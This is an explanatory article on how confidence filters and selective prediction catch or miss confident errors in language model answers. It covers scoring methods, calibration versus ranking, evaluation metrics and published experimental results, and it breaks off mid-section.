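# Confident but wrong answers from language models: what confidence filters catch and what they miss

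## How a confidence filter decides which answers to keep

A confidence filter is a rule that returns a language model's answer only if a confidence score for that answer passes a threshold. Otherwise, the system replies "I don't know" or hands the question to a person or a larger model. The score usually comes from probabilities that the model already computes as it generates the answer, so a basic filter adds almost no computation and needs no outside source of facts. Researchers use the term selective prediction for the general practice of answering some questions and abstaining on others. The answers the system gives should then contain fewer errors.

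Confidence filters remove many errors, but they do not remove a wrong answer that the model rates as highly as its right ones. A wrong answer that scores high enough to pass the filter is called a confident error.

The idea is much older than language models. Chow (1957) treated machine character recognition as a statistical decision problem, with separate weights for errors, rejections and correct readings. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits the cost-based form of this "reject option" to Chow's 1970 paper. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) brought the option to deep networks, using image classifiers, in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. In *SelectiveNet*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) trained a network and its reject rule together.

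Most of the language-model experiments ask short questions of open models with roughly 3 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which limits how far the results generalize. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and warned that larger frontier models may fail differently. One practical reason for using open models is that the usual filter needs the model's probabilities, and commercial providers often expose only the text, as Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) note in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*.

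### From logits to confidence scores

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Before each one it computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, write $L(y; x)$ for the logit of token $y$ after the text $x$, and $V$ for the vocabulary:

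$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(L(y; x))}{\sum_{z \in V} \exp(L(z; x))}$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the values add up to 1. For a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 5, 3 and 1, the exponentials are about 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7. These sum to 171.2, so the probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Only the gaps between logits matter, so logits of 105, 103 and 101 would give the same three probabilities.

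A probability of 0.867 for the token "B" means the model has an 86.7% chance of printing "B" next if it samples from its own distribution. The percentage of such answers that are correct may differ and has to be measured separately.

The simplest confidence score is the **maximum softmax probability**, the probability of the model's most likely next token, measured at the token that states the answer. A chat model may surround its answer with other words, so the filter must first find that token. Plaut and colleagues asked multiple-choice questions and generated each response by always taking the most likely token. They then searched the response for the first "A.", "B." and so on, and recorded the probability of that letter. If the search failed, they tried looser matches. If those failed too, they recorded a confidence of zero and counted the response as wrong.

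Most answers are longer than a letter. For these the usual score is the **sequence probability**, the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer, each conditional on the tokens before it:

$$P(\mathbf{y} \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x)$$

If a filter scores an answer by multiplying its token probabilities, an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.95 and 0.8 scores 0.684. Longer answers score lower even when the model is equally confident in every token. At a probability of 0.95 per token, an answer of four tokens scores 0.81 and one of twenty scores 0.36. Some researchers therefore use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* that this correction assumes long answers are on average no more uncertain than short ones. When the reference answers are short, a lower score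 for a rambling answer may well be appropriate.

The literature uses the abbreviation "MSP" for both quantities. In Plaut and colleagues it means maximum softmax probability, which Geifman and El-Yaniv call "softmax response". In Vashurin and colleagues, and in Kim, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models*, it means "maximum sequence probability", which is the sequence probability just defined. The word "maximum" is imprecise here, because the score is the probability of the answer the model produced, and picking the most likely token at each step does not guarantee the most likely whole answer. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) abbreviates the same score to "SP". The two quantities are equal when the answer is a single token and differ more as answers get longer. Vashurin and colleagues report maximum sequence probability as one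 minus the probability, so a high value means low confidence.

Both scores ignore how the model spreads the rest of its probability. **Entropy** takes that into account:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads. If one model splits its probability evenly between two tokens and another gives 0.5 to one token and 0.01 to each of fifty others, the maximum softmax probability is 0.5 in both cases. But the entropy, using natural logarithms, is 0.69 for the first model and 2.65 for the second. For a whole answer, researchers often average the entropy over its tokens.

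Entropy over tokens has a flaw of its own, which is that language offers many ways to say one thing. A model that wavers between "Paris" and "It's Paris" is not uncertain about anything that matters. **Semantic entropy**, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, measures the spread over meanings in three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same. A smaller model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another, compares the answers in the context of the question. Two answers share a group only if each follows from the other.
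3. Add up the probabilities within each group and compute the entropy over the groups.

In one worked example, a model is asked for the capital of France. If it gives a probability of 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "Rome" and 0.1 to "London", the ordinary entropy is 0.94, and the semantic entropy is the same because all three answers differ in meaning. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome", the ordinary entropy stays at 0.94, but the semantic entropy drops to 0.33 because two answers with a combined probability of 0.9 now have the same meaning.

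The grouping step can go wrong, though it seldom did in the tests that Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) report in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. When they checked the judging model against 300 generations they had labelled by hand, it was right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. The main drawback is that sampling takes many times the work of producing a single answer, even though fewer than twenty samples often sufficed. They also state that the method targets only arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations. If a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, the semantic entropy is zero, as it would be for a right answer given every time.

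Other scores come from prompting the model to assess its own answer. In the P(True) method, the model produces an answer and is then prompted to say whether it is true. The score is the probability of the token "True". The model can also be prompted to state its confidence in words or numbers, which works even when the provider hides all probabilities.

### Coverage and retained error

Whatever the score, the filter itself is one comparison. Geifman and El-Yaniv write $\kappa(x)$ for the confidence on question $x$ and $\theta$ for the threshold, and define a selection function $g(x)$ that equals 1 if $\kappa(x) \geq \theta$ and 0 otherwise. Two numbers then describe how the filter performs. **Coverage** is the share of questions that the system answers, the average of $g(x)$. **Retained error** is the share of wrong answers among those the filter keeps. With $\ell(x)$ equal to 1 for a wrong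 answer and 0 for a right one, it is

$$R = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(x)\, g(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[g(x)]}$$

Many papers call the retained error rate selective risk. Its denominator counts only the kept answers, so the rate can rise even as the number of errors falls.

Here is an invented example of ten answers, sorted by confidence and marked R for right or W for wrong: 0.99 R, 0.97 W, 0.95 R, 0.92 R, 0.88 R, 0.80 W, 0.74 R, 0.60 W, 0.55 R, 0.40 W.

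| Threshold | Answers kept | Wrong among them | Coverage | Retained error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 4 | 100% | 40% |
| 0.85 | 5 | 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.96 | 2 | 1 | 20% | 50% |
| 0.98 | 1 | 0 | 10% | 0% |

At a threshold of 0.85, the filter discards three of the four errors and two right answers, which halves the error rate. A cautious operator might then raise the threshold to 0.96, but this would make the error rate higher than with no filter, because it discards three more right answers and keeps the error made with 0.97 confidence. Only a threshold above 0.97 removes that error, and it leaves just one answer.

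### Ranking is not calibration

A filter uses only the order of the scores. The standard measure of that order is the **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect order gives 1. Six of the ten answers are right and four are wrong, which makes 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 16 of these pairs, so the AUROC is 16/24, or 0.67. The wrong answer with confidence 0.97 is in five of the eight pairs that are in the wrong order.

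**Calibration** is a different property. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that answers given 80% are right 80% of the time. On these ten answers, the model is overconfident in both halves. The top five have an average confidence of 0.94, but four of them (80%) are right. The bottom five average 0.62, but only two (40%) are right.

Plaut and colleagues distinguish calibration from the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Their example is a model that gives a confidence of 0.9 to every right answer and 0.8 to every wrong one. The model is miscalibrated, because its answers at 0.9 are always right and its answers at 0.8 are always wrong, but a threshold of 0.85 keeps every right answer and removes every wrong one. Conversely, a model that gives 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its score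 is useless for filtering because any threshold keeps either all of its answers or none.

Calibration still helps in choosing a threshold. If a model is calibrated, an operator who wants at most 5% errors can set the threshold at 0.95 without checking it against labelled answers. Otherwise, someone has to find the threshold using examples with known answers. Vashurin and colleagues repair calibration without changing the ranking. They use answers of known quality to fit a curve that always rises, from raw score to expected quality. The repaired scores are easier to interpret, but they don't improve the filter because the answers stay in the same order.

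### Measuring a filter over all thresholds

AUROC counts a misordered pair the same wherever it sits in the ranking, which is an important weakness when the concern is confident errors. If the ten answers were ordered R R R R W W W W R R, from highest confidence to lowest, each of the four wrong answers would outrank two right ones, again giving eight misordered pairs and an AUROC of 0.67. But this list has no errors among its top four answers, whereas the original has one in second place, so the new list is much better for someone who wants a small set of trustworthy answers. Phillips and colleagues likewise argue that, in real evaluations, a strong AUROC does not imply reliable behaviour at strict thresholds.

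The **risk-coverage curve** shows the difference by plotting retained error against coverage as the threshold moves. For the original list, the retained error at coverages of 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% is 0, 50, 33, 25, 20, 33, 29, 38, 33 and 40%. A good score keeps the curve low for as long as possible. The area under the curve summarizes it in one number, and lower is better. Averaged over those ten points, the area is 0.30 for the original list, 0.23 for the rearranged one and 0.40 for a random order.

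Even a perfect order has an area above zero if the model makes mistakes, because at full coverage the system must answer every question, including those it gets wrong. With four errors in ten answers, the perfect order has an area of 0.11. Phillips and colleagues therefore report the *excess* area over that of a perfect order, which is 0.19 for the original list and 0.12 for the rearranged one.

Much of the literature on language models uses another summary, the **prediction rejection ratio**. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, describe it for translation and speech recognition. Imagine that the system passes its least confident outputs to a human expert, who corrects them. As it passes on more, the error over the *whole* set falls, and reaches zero once the expert has everything. If the order is random, the error falls along a straight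 line. If the order is perfect, the error reaches zero as soon as the expert has seen every mistake. The ratio measures how much of the possible gain over the random line a score achieves:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{area between the random line and the score's curve}}{\text{area between the random line and the perfect curve}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the score ranks the answers perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than random. If the ratio is negative, the score tends to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. For the original ten answers, the area is 0.20 under the random line, 0.16 under the score's curve and 0.08 under the perfect curve, so the ratio is (0.20 − 0.16)/(0.20 − 0.08), or 0.33.

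When every answer is either right or wrong, this ratio equals twice the AUROC minus one, so it has the same weakness, and the rearranged list also gets 0.33. The ratio is more useful for answers of graded quality, such as translations or free-form replies. To compute an AUROC for those, you need a cut-off for how good an answer must be to count as right, and Vashurin and colleagues complain that past cut-offs have been quite arbitrary.

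The formula varies between papers. Vashurin and colleagues drop the human expert and average the quality of the outputs that remain, which turns the calculation into an upside-down risk-coverage curve. By that version, the original list scores about 0.34 and the rearranged list 0.59. *ReDAct* (2026), which concerns AI agents that defer to a larger model when unsure, also uses the average quality of what remains, but stops at a rejection rate of 50% so that heavy rejection does not inflate the result. This is sensible, but it leaves out the strictest thresholds, so a list can score well and still have a confident error near the very top. When the two lists are scored only down to half coverage, their order reverses, with about 0.37 for the original and 0.07 for the rearranged one.

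The ratio does not depend on how often the model errs, which should allow comparisons between models. Malinin and Gales consider this a strength. Kim and colleagues are more cautious and compare scores only within a single model and dataset.

### Answers from a passage and answers from memory

Filters face two rather different jobs. In **grounded question answering**, the prompt contains a passage and the model must answer from it. In **parametric question answering**, also called closed-book, there is no passage, and the model must rely on what it learned in training. A grounded error can come from misreading a text that has the answer in plain sight. A parametric error may mean that the model never learned the fact. Four public datasets recur in the experiments:

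- **TriviaQA.** Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, collected 95,000 questions and answers by trivia enthusiasts, and gathered documents with supporting evidence separately.
- **SQuAD.** Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, had crowdworkers write more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles; each answer is a segment of the passage.
- **CoQA.** Reddy and Chen (2018), in *CoQA*, built conversations about a passage, with free-form answers and questions that depend on earlier turns; *A Survey on Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) gives its size as 127,000 questions from 8,000 dialogues.
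- **bAbI.** Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015), in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, generated 20 kinds of toy task from a simulated world, for example a few sentences about Mary's movements and then the question of where she is.

The same questions can test either reading comprehension or the knowledge stored in a model's parameters, depending on whether the experiment supplies the source text. Joshi and colleagues designed TriviaQA for reading comprehension, but Kim and colleagues leave out the documents and use it to test parametric knowledge. They also run SQuAD questions with and without the passage.

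### Fragile answers

If a right answer and a wrong answer both have a confidence of 0.97, no threshold can separate them. Slightly changing the prompt or the model's internals might. A **fragile answer** is one that changes, or loses much of its probability, after such a change. The hope is that a well-supported answer rests on several redundant routes through the model, while a lucky or mistaken one depends on a single route. Kim and colleagues call answers that combine a high score with this instability "confident-but-fragile".

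A filter can look for instability by drawing several answers from the same model with the same prompt and checking whether they agree. This is the most common method and needs only the text of the answers. It is also the weakest test of fragility in the strict sense, because neither the model nor the question changes. If a one-token answer has a probability of 0.97, ten fresh draws will all give that answer about 74% of the time, whether it is right or wrong, and the draws only estimate a probability the filter already had. Sampling is more useful for longer answers, where it can show that many different wordings have the same meaning.

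A tester can check whether an answer is stable by rephrasing the question, reordering the options or adding a distracting remark, none of which should change the right answer. For example, *Communication-Efficient Hybrid Language Model via Uncertainty-Aware Opportunistic and Compressed Transmission* (2025) describes an uncertainty measure that draws one token for each of 20 paraphrases of the same input.

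The remaining method alters the model's internals while keeping the prompt fixed. Kim and colleagues randomly switch off about 15% of the attention heads in one layer (the components that carry information from one part of the text to another). They repeat this forty times and measure how much the resulting predictions disagree. This requires full access to the model, which rules out most commercial systems, but it can reveal that a prediction depends on a few heads, which the original probability does not show.

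## How well a model's own probability separates right answers from wrong ones

Confidence filtering is easiest with multiple-choice questions, because one token carries the whole answer. Plaut and colleagues tested this case in 2024 on 14 chat models, 12 of them open models with 6 to 70 billion parameters and the other two OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. They used up to 6,000 questions from each of five public datasets: ARC-Challenge (school science), HellaSwag (picking the likeliest continuation of a scene), MMLU (exam questions from 57 subjects), TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions) and WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). Each question was asked in two phrasings, and the models gave almost 600,000 responses in total.

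For each model, Plaut and colleagues averaged the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability over ten combinations of dataset and phrasing. The averages ranged from 0.518 for Falcon 7B, hardly better than chance, to 0.855 for GPT-4 Turbo. More accurate models had higher averages (correlation 0.83 across the 14 models). Calibration error had no clear correlation with accuracy (−0.21, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models), and most of the models were overconfident. Chat training distorts a model's probabilities, but in the better models it preserves much of their ranking.

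Accuracy is only a rough guide to how well a particular model's filter will work. Mixtral 8x7B answered 69% of the questions correctly and had an AUROC of 0.616, while Llama 3 8B answered 59% correctly and had an AUROC of 0.712. AUROC also varies by dataset. The models were about as accurate on WinoGrande as on HellaSwag (59% and 58% correct), but their average AUROC was 0.579 on WinoGrande and 0.678 on HellaSwag. Plaut and colleagues guess that the AUROC is lower on WinoGrande because its questions are deliberately tricky. In one of them, Neil tells Craig that "he" has to take care of the child, and even a human reader may be unsure who "he" is. GPT-4 Turbo still had an AUROC of 0.777 on WinoGrande.

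### Setting a threshold with twenty labelled questions

Plaut and colleagues tested whether this ranking is useful in practice by letting the models abstain. A right answer earned 1 point, an abstention earned 0, and a wrong answer lost either 1 or 2 points. If a wrong answer loses $c$ points and the chance of being right is $p$, answering beats abstaining on average only when $p - c(1-p) > 0$, that is, when $p > c/(1+c)$. This break-even chance is one half for a penalty of 1 and two thirds for a penalty of 2. Because the models' probabilities were miscalibrated, Plaut and colleagues could not simply use these values as thresholds. Instead, they drew 20 questions with known answers, found the threshold that scored best on them, and applied it to the remaining questions.

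The table gives results for six of the models with the 2-point penalty. Scores are points per 100 questions.

| Model | AUROC | Score without filter | Score with filter | Coverage | Error without filter | Retained error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 0.518 | −112.9 | −2.7 | 5% | 71% | 52% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.616 | 7.1 | 15.8 | 73% | 31% | 26% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.712 | −24.3 | 10.3 | 48% | 41% | 26% |
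| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.757 | 1.7 | 27.0 | 39% | 33% | 10% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.817 | 35.2 | 46.5 | 58% | 22% | 6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.855 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 90% | 13% | 9% |

The error rates follow from the scores and the coverage. If a model gives $C$ right and $W$ wrong answers per 100 questions, its coverage is $C + W$ and its score is $C - 2W$. For GPT-4 Turbo with the filter, $C + W = 90.4$ and $C - 2W = 65.2$, so $C = 82.0$ and $W = 8.4$. The error rate among the retained answers is therefore 8.4/90.4, or 9.3%.

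Falcon 7B had the largest gain in the table, 110 points, but it is the least impressive because the model answered almost nothing and got about half of its few answers wrong. Its score was still below the zero it would have got by refusing every question. The results for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B are more useful, since the filter cut their error rates by more than two thirds, though they answered far fewer questions. With the 1-point penalty, the gains were much smaller. Llama 3 70B never abstained and stayed at 56.8 points, and GPT-4 Turbo went from 73.3 to 73.6.

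With the 2-point penalty, GPT-4 Turbo scored almost as well with twenty labels (65.2) as when half of all the questions served as labels (66.0). Ten labels were too few for some models, as GPT-4 Turbo gained nothing from the filter and Mixtral dropped from 7.1 to 4.9. Even with twenty labels, the filter caused some losses that don't show in the averages. On ARC-Challenge with the 1-point penalty, it lowered Mistral 7B's score from 41.9 to 35.2. The thresholds were also tuned on the same kind of question they filtered, and a threshold can do worse on new material.

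### Why a good AUROC still leaves confident errors

GPT-4 Turbo had the best AUROC of the 14 models, but its filter still missed most of its errors. The model got about 13 of every 100 questions wrong. The filter removed 5 of those errors, along with 5 right answers, and missed the other 8 errors.

A stricter threshold would catch more wrong answers, but the AUROC alone does not determine how many. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy implies 866 right answers and 134 wrong ones per 1,000 questions. An AUROC of 0.855 means that a wrong answer scores higher, on average, than 14.5% of the right ones. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that keeps half of the right answers (433) also keeps about 9 wrong ones, so about 2% of the kept answers are wrong.

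But nearly the same AUROC also arises if 19 of the wrong answers rank above every right answer and the other 115 rank below all of them. The threshold that keeps 433 right answers then keeps all 19 errors, for a retained error of 4%. Raising the threshold increases the retained error, to 19% among the 100 most confident answers, because it removes every right answer before any of those 19 errors.

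The number of errors a model makes before filtering matters as much as how well its probabilities rank its answers. Under the bell-curve assumption, a filter that keeps 293 of the 586 right answers from a model with Llama 3 8B's accuracy and AUROC also keeps about 89 wrong ones, a retained error of 23%. A weak model is harder to filter both because it makes more errors and because its probabilities are worse at picking them out.

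### Newer models and models that reason first

Work from 2025 and 2026 supports treating ranking and calibration separately. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to have higher calibration error, with an average correlation of 0.76, whereas Plaut and colleagues had found no relation. The correlation between calibration error and AUROC was close to zero (−0.15), so a model's calibration error is a poor guide to how well its probabilities will work in a filter.

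Newer models also tend to give their answers probabilities close to 1. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" from GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B on three sets of two-way questions. Depending on the model and dataset, 65 to 94% of the answers had a probability above 0.99. A threshold of 0.99 would let most of these answers through, and any useful threshold would have to be higher.

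Dividing the logits by a constant greater than 1 spreads out the model's probabilities without changing their order. When Sun and colleagues could choose only from a fixed grid of 200 thresholds, this raised the share of questions that GPT-4o-mini could answer with at most 5% errors from 0–5% to 63–75%. The ranking was already good, but the grid was too coarse to use it. Rescaling would not help an operator who can set the threshold to any decimal place.

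Models that write out their reasoning before they answer, as many current systems do, pose a harder problem. In tests in *Complexity-aware fine-tuning* (2025) that used entropy as the score, reasoning first gave higher accuracy but a lower AUROC than answering immediately with a single token. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports the same tradeoff for models that answer questions about images, and sequence probability was among the scores that got worse. Its explanation is that the reasoning commits the model to an answer before the answer appears. If the reasoning ends in "so it must be B", the model will almost certainly answer "B", whether or not the reasoning was sound. The probability then measures how well the answer agrees with the reasoning, and is a poor guide to whether the reasoning was right.

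### Answers in free text

When an answer is longer than a single letter, the filter has to use something like the sequence probability, which is the product of the token probabilities and so tends to fall as the answer gets longer. Four tokens at 0.9 each give 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. With a threshold of 0.8, the filter would discard that answer but keep a one-token answer at 0.85, although the model was less sure of that token than of any token in the longer answer. To pass the same threshold, a four-token answer needs a geometric mean of about 0.946 per token, and an eighteen-token answer needs about 0.988.

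A right answer can also score low because the model splits its probability among several wordings. Suppose a model is asked who wrote *Middlemarch* and gives 0.5 to "George Eliot", 0.25 to "Mary Ann Evans" and 0.2 to "It was George Eliot". It has put 95% of its probability on the right person, but the answer it prints scores only 0.5. If asked for the year of publication, it might put 0.8 on a single wrong year, which can be written only one way. A filter that discards answers scoring below 0.7 would keep the wrong year and discard the right author.

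Kim and colleagues measured how well sequence probability still separates right answers from wrong ones in four models without chat training. The figures below are prediction rejection ratios, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is a random one.

| Model | TriviaQA, no documents | CoQA | SQuAD | bAbI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.76 |
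| Llama-2-7B | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

A higher ratio on one dataset does not mean that the filter lets through a smaller share of wrong answers there, and Kim and colleagues warn against comparing levels between datasets. In the half of Qwen3-4B's answers with the highest sequence probability, they found that 34.4% were wrong on TriviaQA, where the ratio is 0.72, and 13.6% were wrong on CoQA, where it is 0.45. The model made so many errors on TriviaQA that even a good ranking left many among the confident answers.

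The lowest figure, 0.18 for Llama-2-7B on SQuAD, reflects an extreme case of length bias. The model's outputs contained only spaces or line breaks 28.5% of the time. Wrong answers averaged 7.0 tokens and right ones 12.7, so multiplying the token probabilities favoured the wrong answers. The AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. (The rejection ratio stayed positive because Kim and colleagues computed it from a graded quality score, whereas the AUROC requires each answer to be classed as right or wrong.) Perplexity, which averages over the tokens and so removes the effect of length, reached 0.73 on the same outputs. Checking for blank answers would presumably also have fixed much of the problem.

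Correcting for length does not always help. On CoQA, where Qwen3-4B's typical answer had four tokens, perplexity did slightly worse than sequence probability on all four models. On SQuAD, where its typical answer had eighteen, perplexity did better on three of the four. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) cautions that dividing by length can introduce a new bias.

Semantic entropy adds up the probabilities of different wordings of the same answer, which made little difference when answers were short. With ten samples per question, it matched sequence probability to two decimal places on TriviaQA for all four models and scored at most 0.02 higher on CoQA. On SQuAD, it scored well above sequence probability for three models and slightly below it for Qwen3-4B.

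Answer length can also distort the evaluation. Many experiments grade free-text answers automatically, by word overlap with a reference answer or by similarity of meaning, and some of these grades depend on length. If long answers get both lower grades and lower confidence scores, the two will agree for a reason unrelated to correctness. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) tested this by using the length of an answer as its confidence score. Under the overlap and similarity grades, length alone was competitive with methods designed to measure confidence. When a language model judged the answers instead, length ranked last. This effect probably inflated some of the good results for sequence probability in earlier work.

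### When the provider hides the probabilities

Many users cannot compute any of these scores because their model does not provide token probabilities. Seven of the nine models that Sun and colleagues tested did not provide them. According to OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion*, the available settings differ by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. According to a thread on the company's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, the GPT-5 series returns the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer obtained the probabilities by switching reasoning off, but lost them again when the output had to follow a fixed data format.

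The obvious substitute for token probability is to ask the model how confident it is. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most people rely on this stated confidence in practice, but that it is not interchangeable with token probability. A model can be well calibrated in one and badly calibrated in the other.

Studies disagree about whether a model's stated confidence or its token probability better separates right answers from wrong ones. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) traced much of this disagreement to the prompt used when measuring token probability. They asked five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters for a short answer and the probability that it was correct. Then they held the answers fixed and measured their token probabilities, averaged to remove the effect of length, after different prompts. Stated confidence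 had an average AUROC of 0.702. Token probability reached 0.757 when measured after the prompt that had produced the answer, but only 0.568 when the same answer was placed after the bare question. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, this choice alone reversed which score was better. Token probability is therefore slightly better for a filter on average, provided it is measured after the prompt that produced the answer.

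*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found a wider gap. Across four models, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for the study's calibrated confidence measure. Recalibrating the stated values reduced their calibration error from 0.16–0.27 to at most 0.032 but did not close the gap in AUROC.

Presenting a model's answer as the user's also makes its stated confidence less inflated, which improves calibration. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six open chat models the same answer either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. Stated confidence was on average 18 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own. Presenting it as the user's helps a filter only if this lowers confidence in wrong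 answers more than in right ones, since an equal drop leaves their order unchanged.

*Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (Cacioli, 2026) tested twenty models, including more recent commercial ones, on 524 questions each. For each answer, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet on it. Together, the two choices give a four-level confidence scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest AUROC, 0.717. GPT-5.4 reached 0.646 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.617. Gemini 3.1 Pro was near chance at 0.522, because it kept 97% of its answers and was right equally often on those it kept and those it withdrew. Filtering can still be worthwhile at these AUROCs. Sonnet 4.6 was right on 92.7% of all questions and on 98.7% of the 30% it was surest about.

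DeepSeek-R1 tended to keep its wrong answers and withdraw its right ones, giving an AUROC of 0.031. The answers it kept were right 25% of the time, and those it withdrew were right 99% of the time. Reversing its choices would give an AUROC of 0.969, so they separated right answers from wrong ones well but in the wrong direction, possibly because the model read the options the wrong way round. An operator who used this filter without checking it against some known answers would have shown users mostly errors. These figures come from one set of questions and a coarse scale, so they are better evidence about this way of asking than about the best the models could do.

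Coarseness is also a problem for stated percentages. Sun and colleagues asked nine models yes/no questions and had them state their confidence in each answer. Each model used between 1 and 13 distinct confidence levels per dataset, with a median of 6. In the median case, 58% of the answers shared a single level. Any threshold must keep or discard all of those answers together, so it cannot separate the confident errors from the correct answers. Sun and colleagues report that the stated values rank cases well, but their main measure is how well the values separate "yes" cases from "no" cases. An accurate model can do well on that measure even if its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Asking for three decimal places made the ranking worse in all six combinations they tried.

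Sun and colleagues obtained a finer confidence scale by asking each model ten narrower questions about the same case and training a small statistical model to combine the replies. The median number of confidence levels rose from 6 to 228, but the risk-coverage curve got worse in 12 of the 25 combinations and better in 10. The losses tended to be larger for the stronger models, whose single stated confidence was already hard to improve on. The method also requires ten calls per question and at least 155 labelled examples.

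For reasoning models, a method that looks more promising is to ask the same question repeatedly, in the same words, and combine the model's stated confidence with the agreement between its replies. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026), this combination gave a higher AUROC on mathematics than either signal alone.

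## How a wrong answer comes to have high confidence

Suppose a calibrated model gives 1,000 answers a confidence of exactly 0.95. About 50 of them will be wrong. A confidence filter cannot separate these from the roughly 950 right answers, because all 1,000 have the same score and any threshold either keeps them all or discards them all.

This limit applies to the score, and another measurement may overcome it. For example, the 1,000 answers might consist of 900 that are right 99% of the time and 100 that are right 59% of the time. That makes 891 + 59 = 950 right answers, so a score of 0.95 for all of them is calibrated on average. If a second signal identified the smaller group, the filter could discard it and remove 41 of the 50 errors. Researchers try to find such a signal by sampling again, changing the prompt or disabling parts of the model.

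### What recalibration can change

Recalibration keeps the answers in the same order if it always gives a higher new score to a higher raw score. The answers that passed a threshold of $t$ are then exactly the ones that pass the new threshold $f(t)$, where $f$ is the recalibration rule, so the risk-coverage curve stays the same. A rule with flat stretches gives some different raw scores the same new score, which leaves the operator fewer thresholds to choose from. Recalibration might lower the scores of all 1,000 answers in the example from 0.95 to 0.90, but the answers would still share a single score.

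Temperature scaling, a common form of recalibration, divides every logit by the same constant, the temperature. With two options this preserves the order of the answers, as it did for the yes/no questions of Sun and colleagues. With three or more, it preserves the order of the options within a question, but it can change which of two *questions* has the more confident answer. At a temperature of 2, the new probabilities are the square roots of the old ones, rescaled to add up to 1:

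| Question | Probabilities of the four options | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.64, 0.12, 0.12, 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| B | 0.60, 0.38, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.49 |

A threshold that keeps only one of these answers would keep A before scaling and B afterwards. Question A has three moderately likely alternatives, which all gain probability when the distribution flattens, whereas B has only one serious alternative. The new ranking may be better or worse than the old one. Temperature scaling can therefore change a risk-coverage curve, but it doesn't add any information about which answers are wrong.

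### Why pretraining favours calibrated answers

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Its loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the token that came next. Overconfidence increases this loss. Suppose that on some group of questions the model puts 70% of its probability on one answer, which is right 60% of the time. If we count only "this answer" and "anything else", its average loss is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3, or 0.696. Lowering the 70% to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673 without the model learning any new facts.

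Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* to explain why pretrained models can be calibrated over meanings even though they are trained only on tokens. They measured confidence by sampling 50 answers to a question, grouping the ones that meant the same, and taking the largest group's share. If a model is calibrated in this sense, then on questions where the largest group has 70% of the samples, that group's answer is right 70% of the time. Their argument has three steps.

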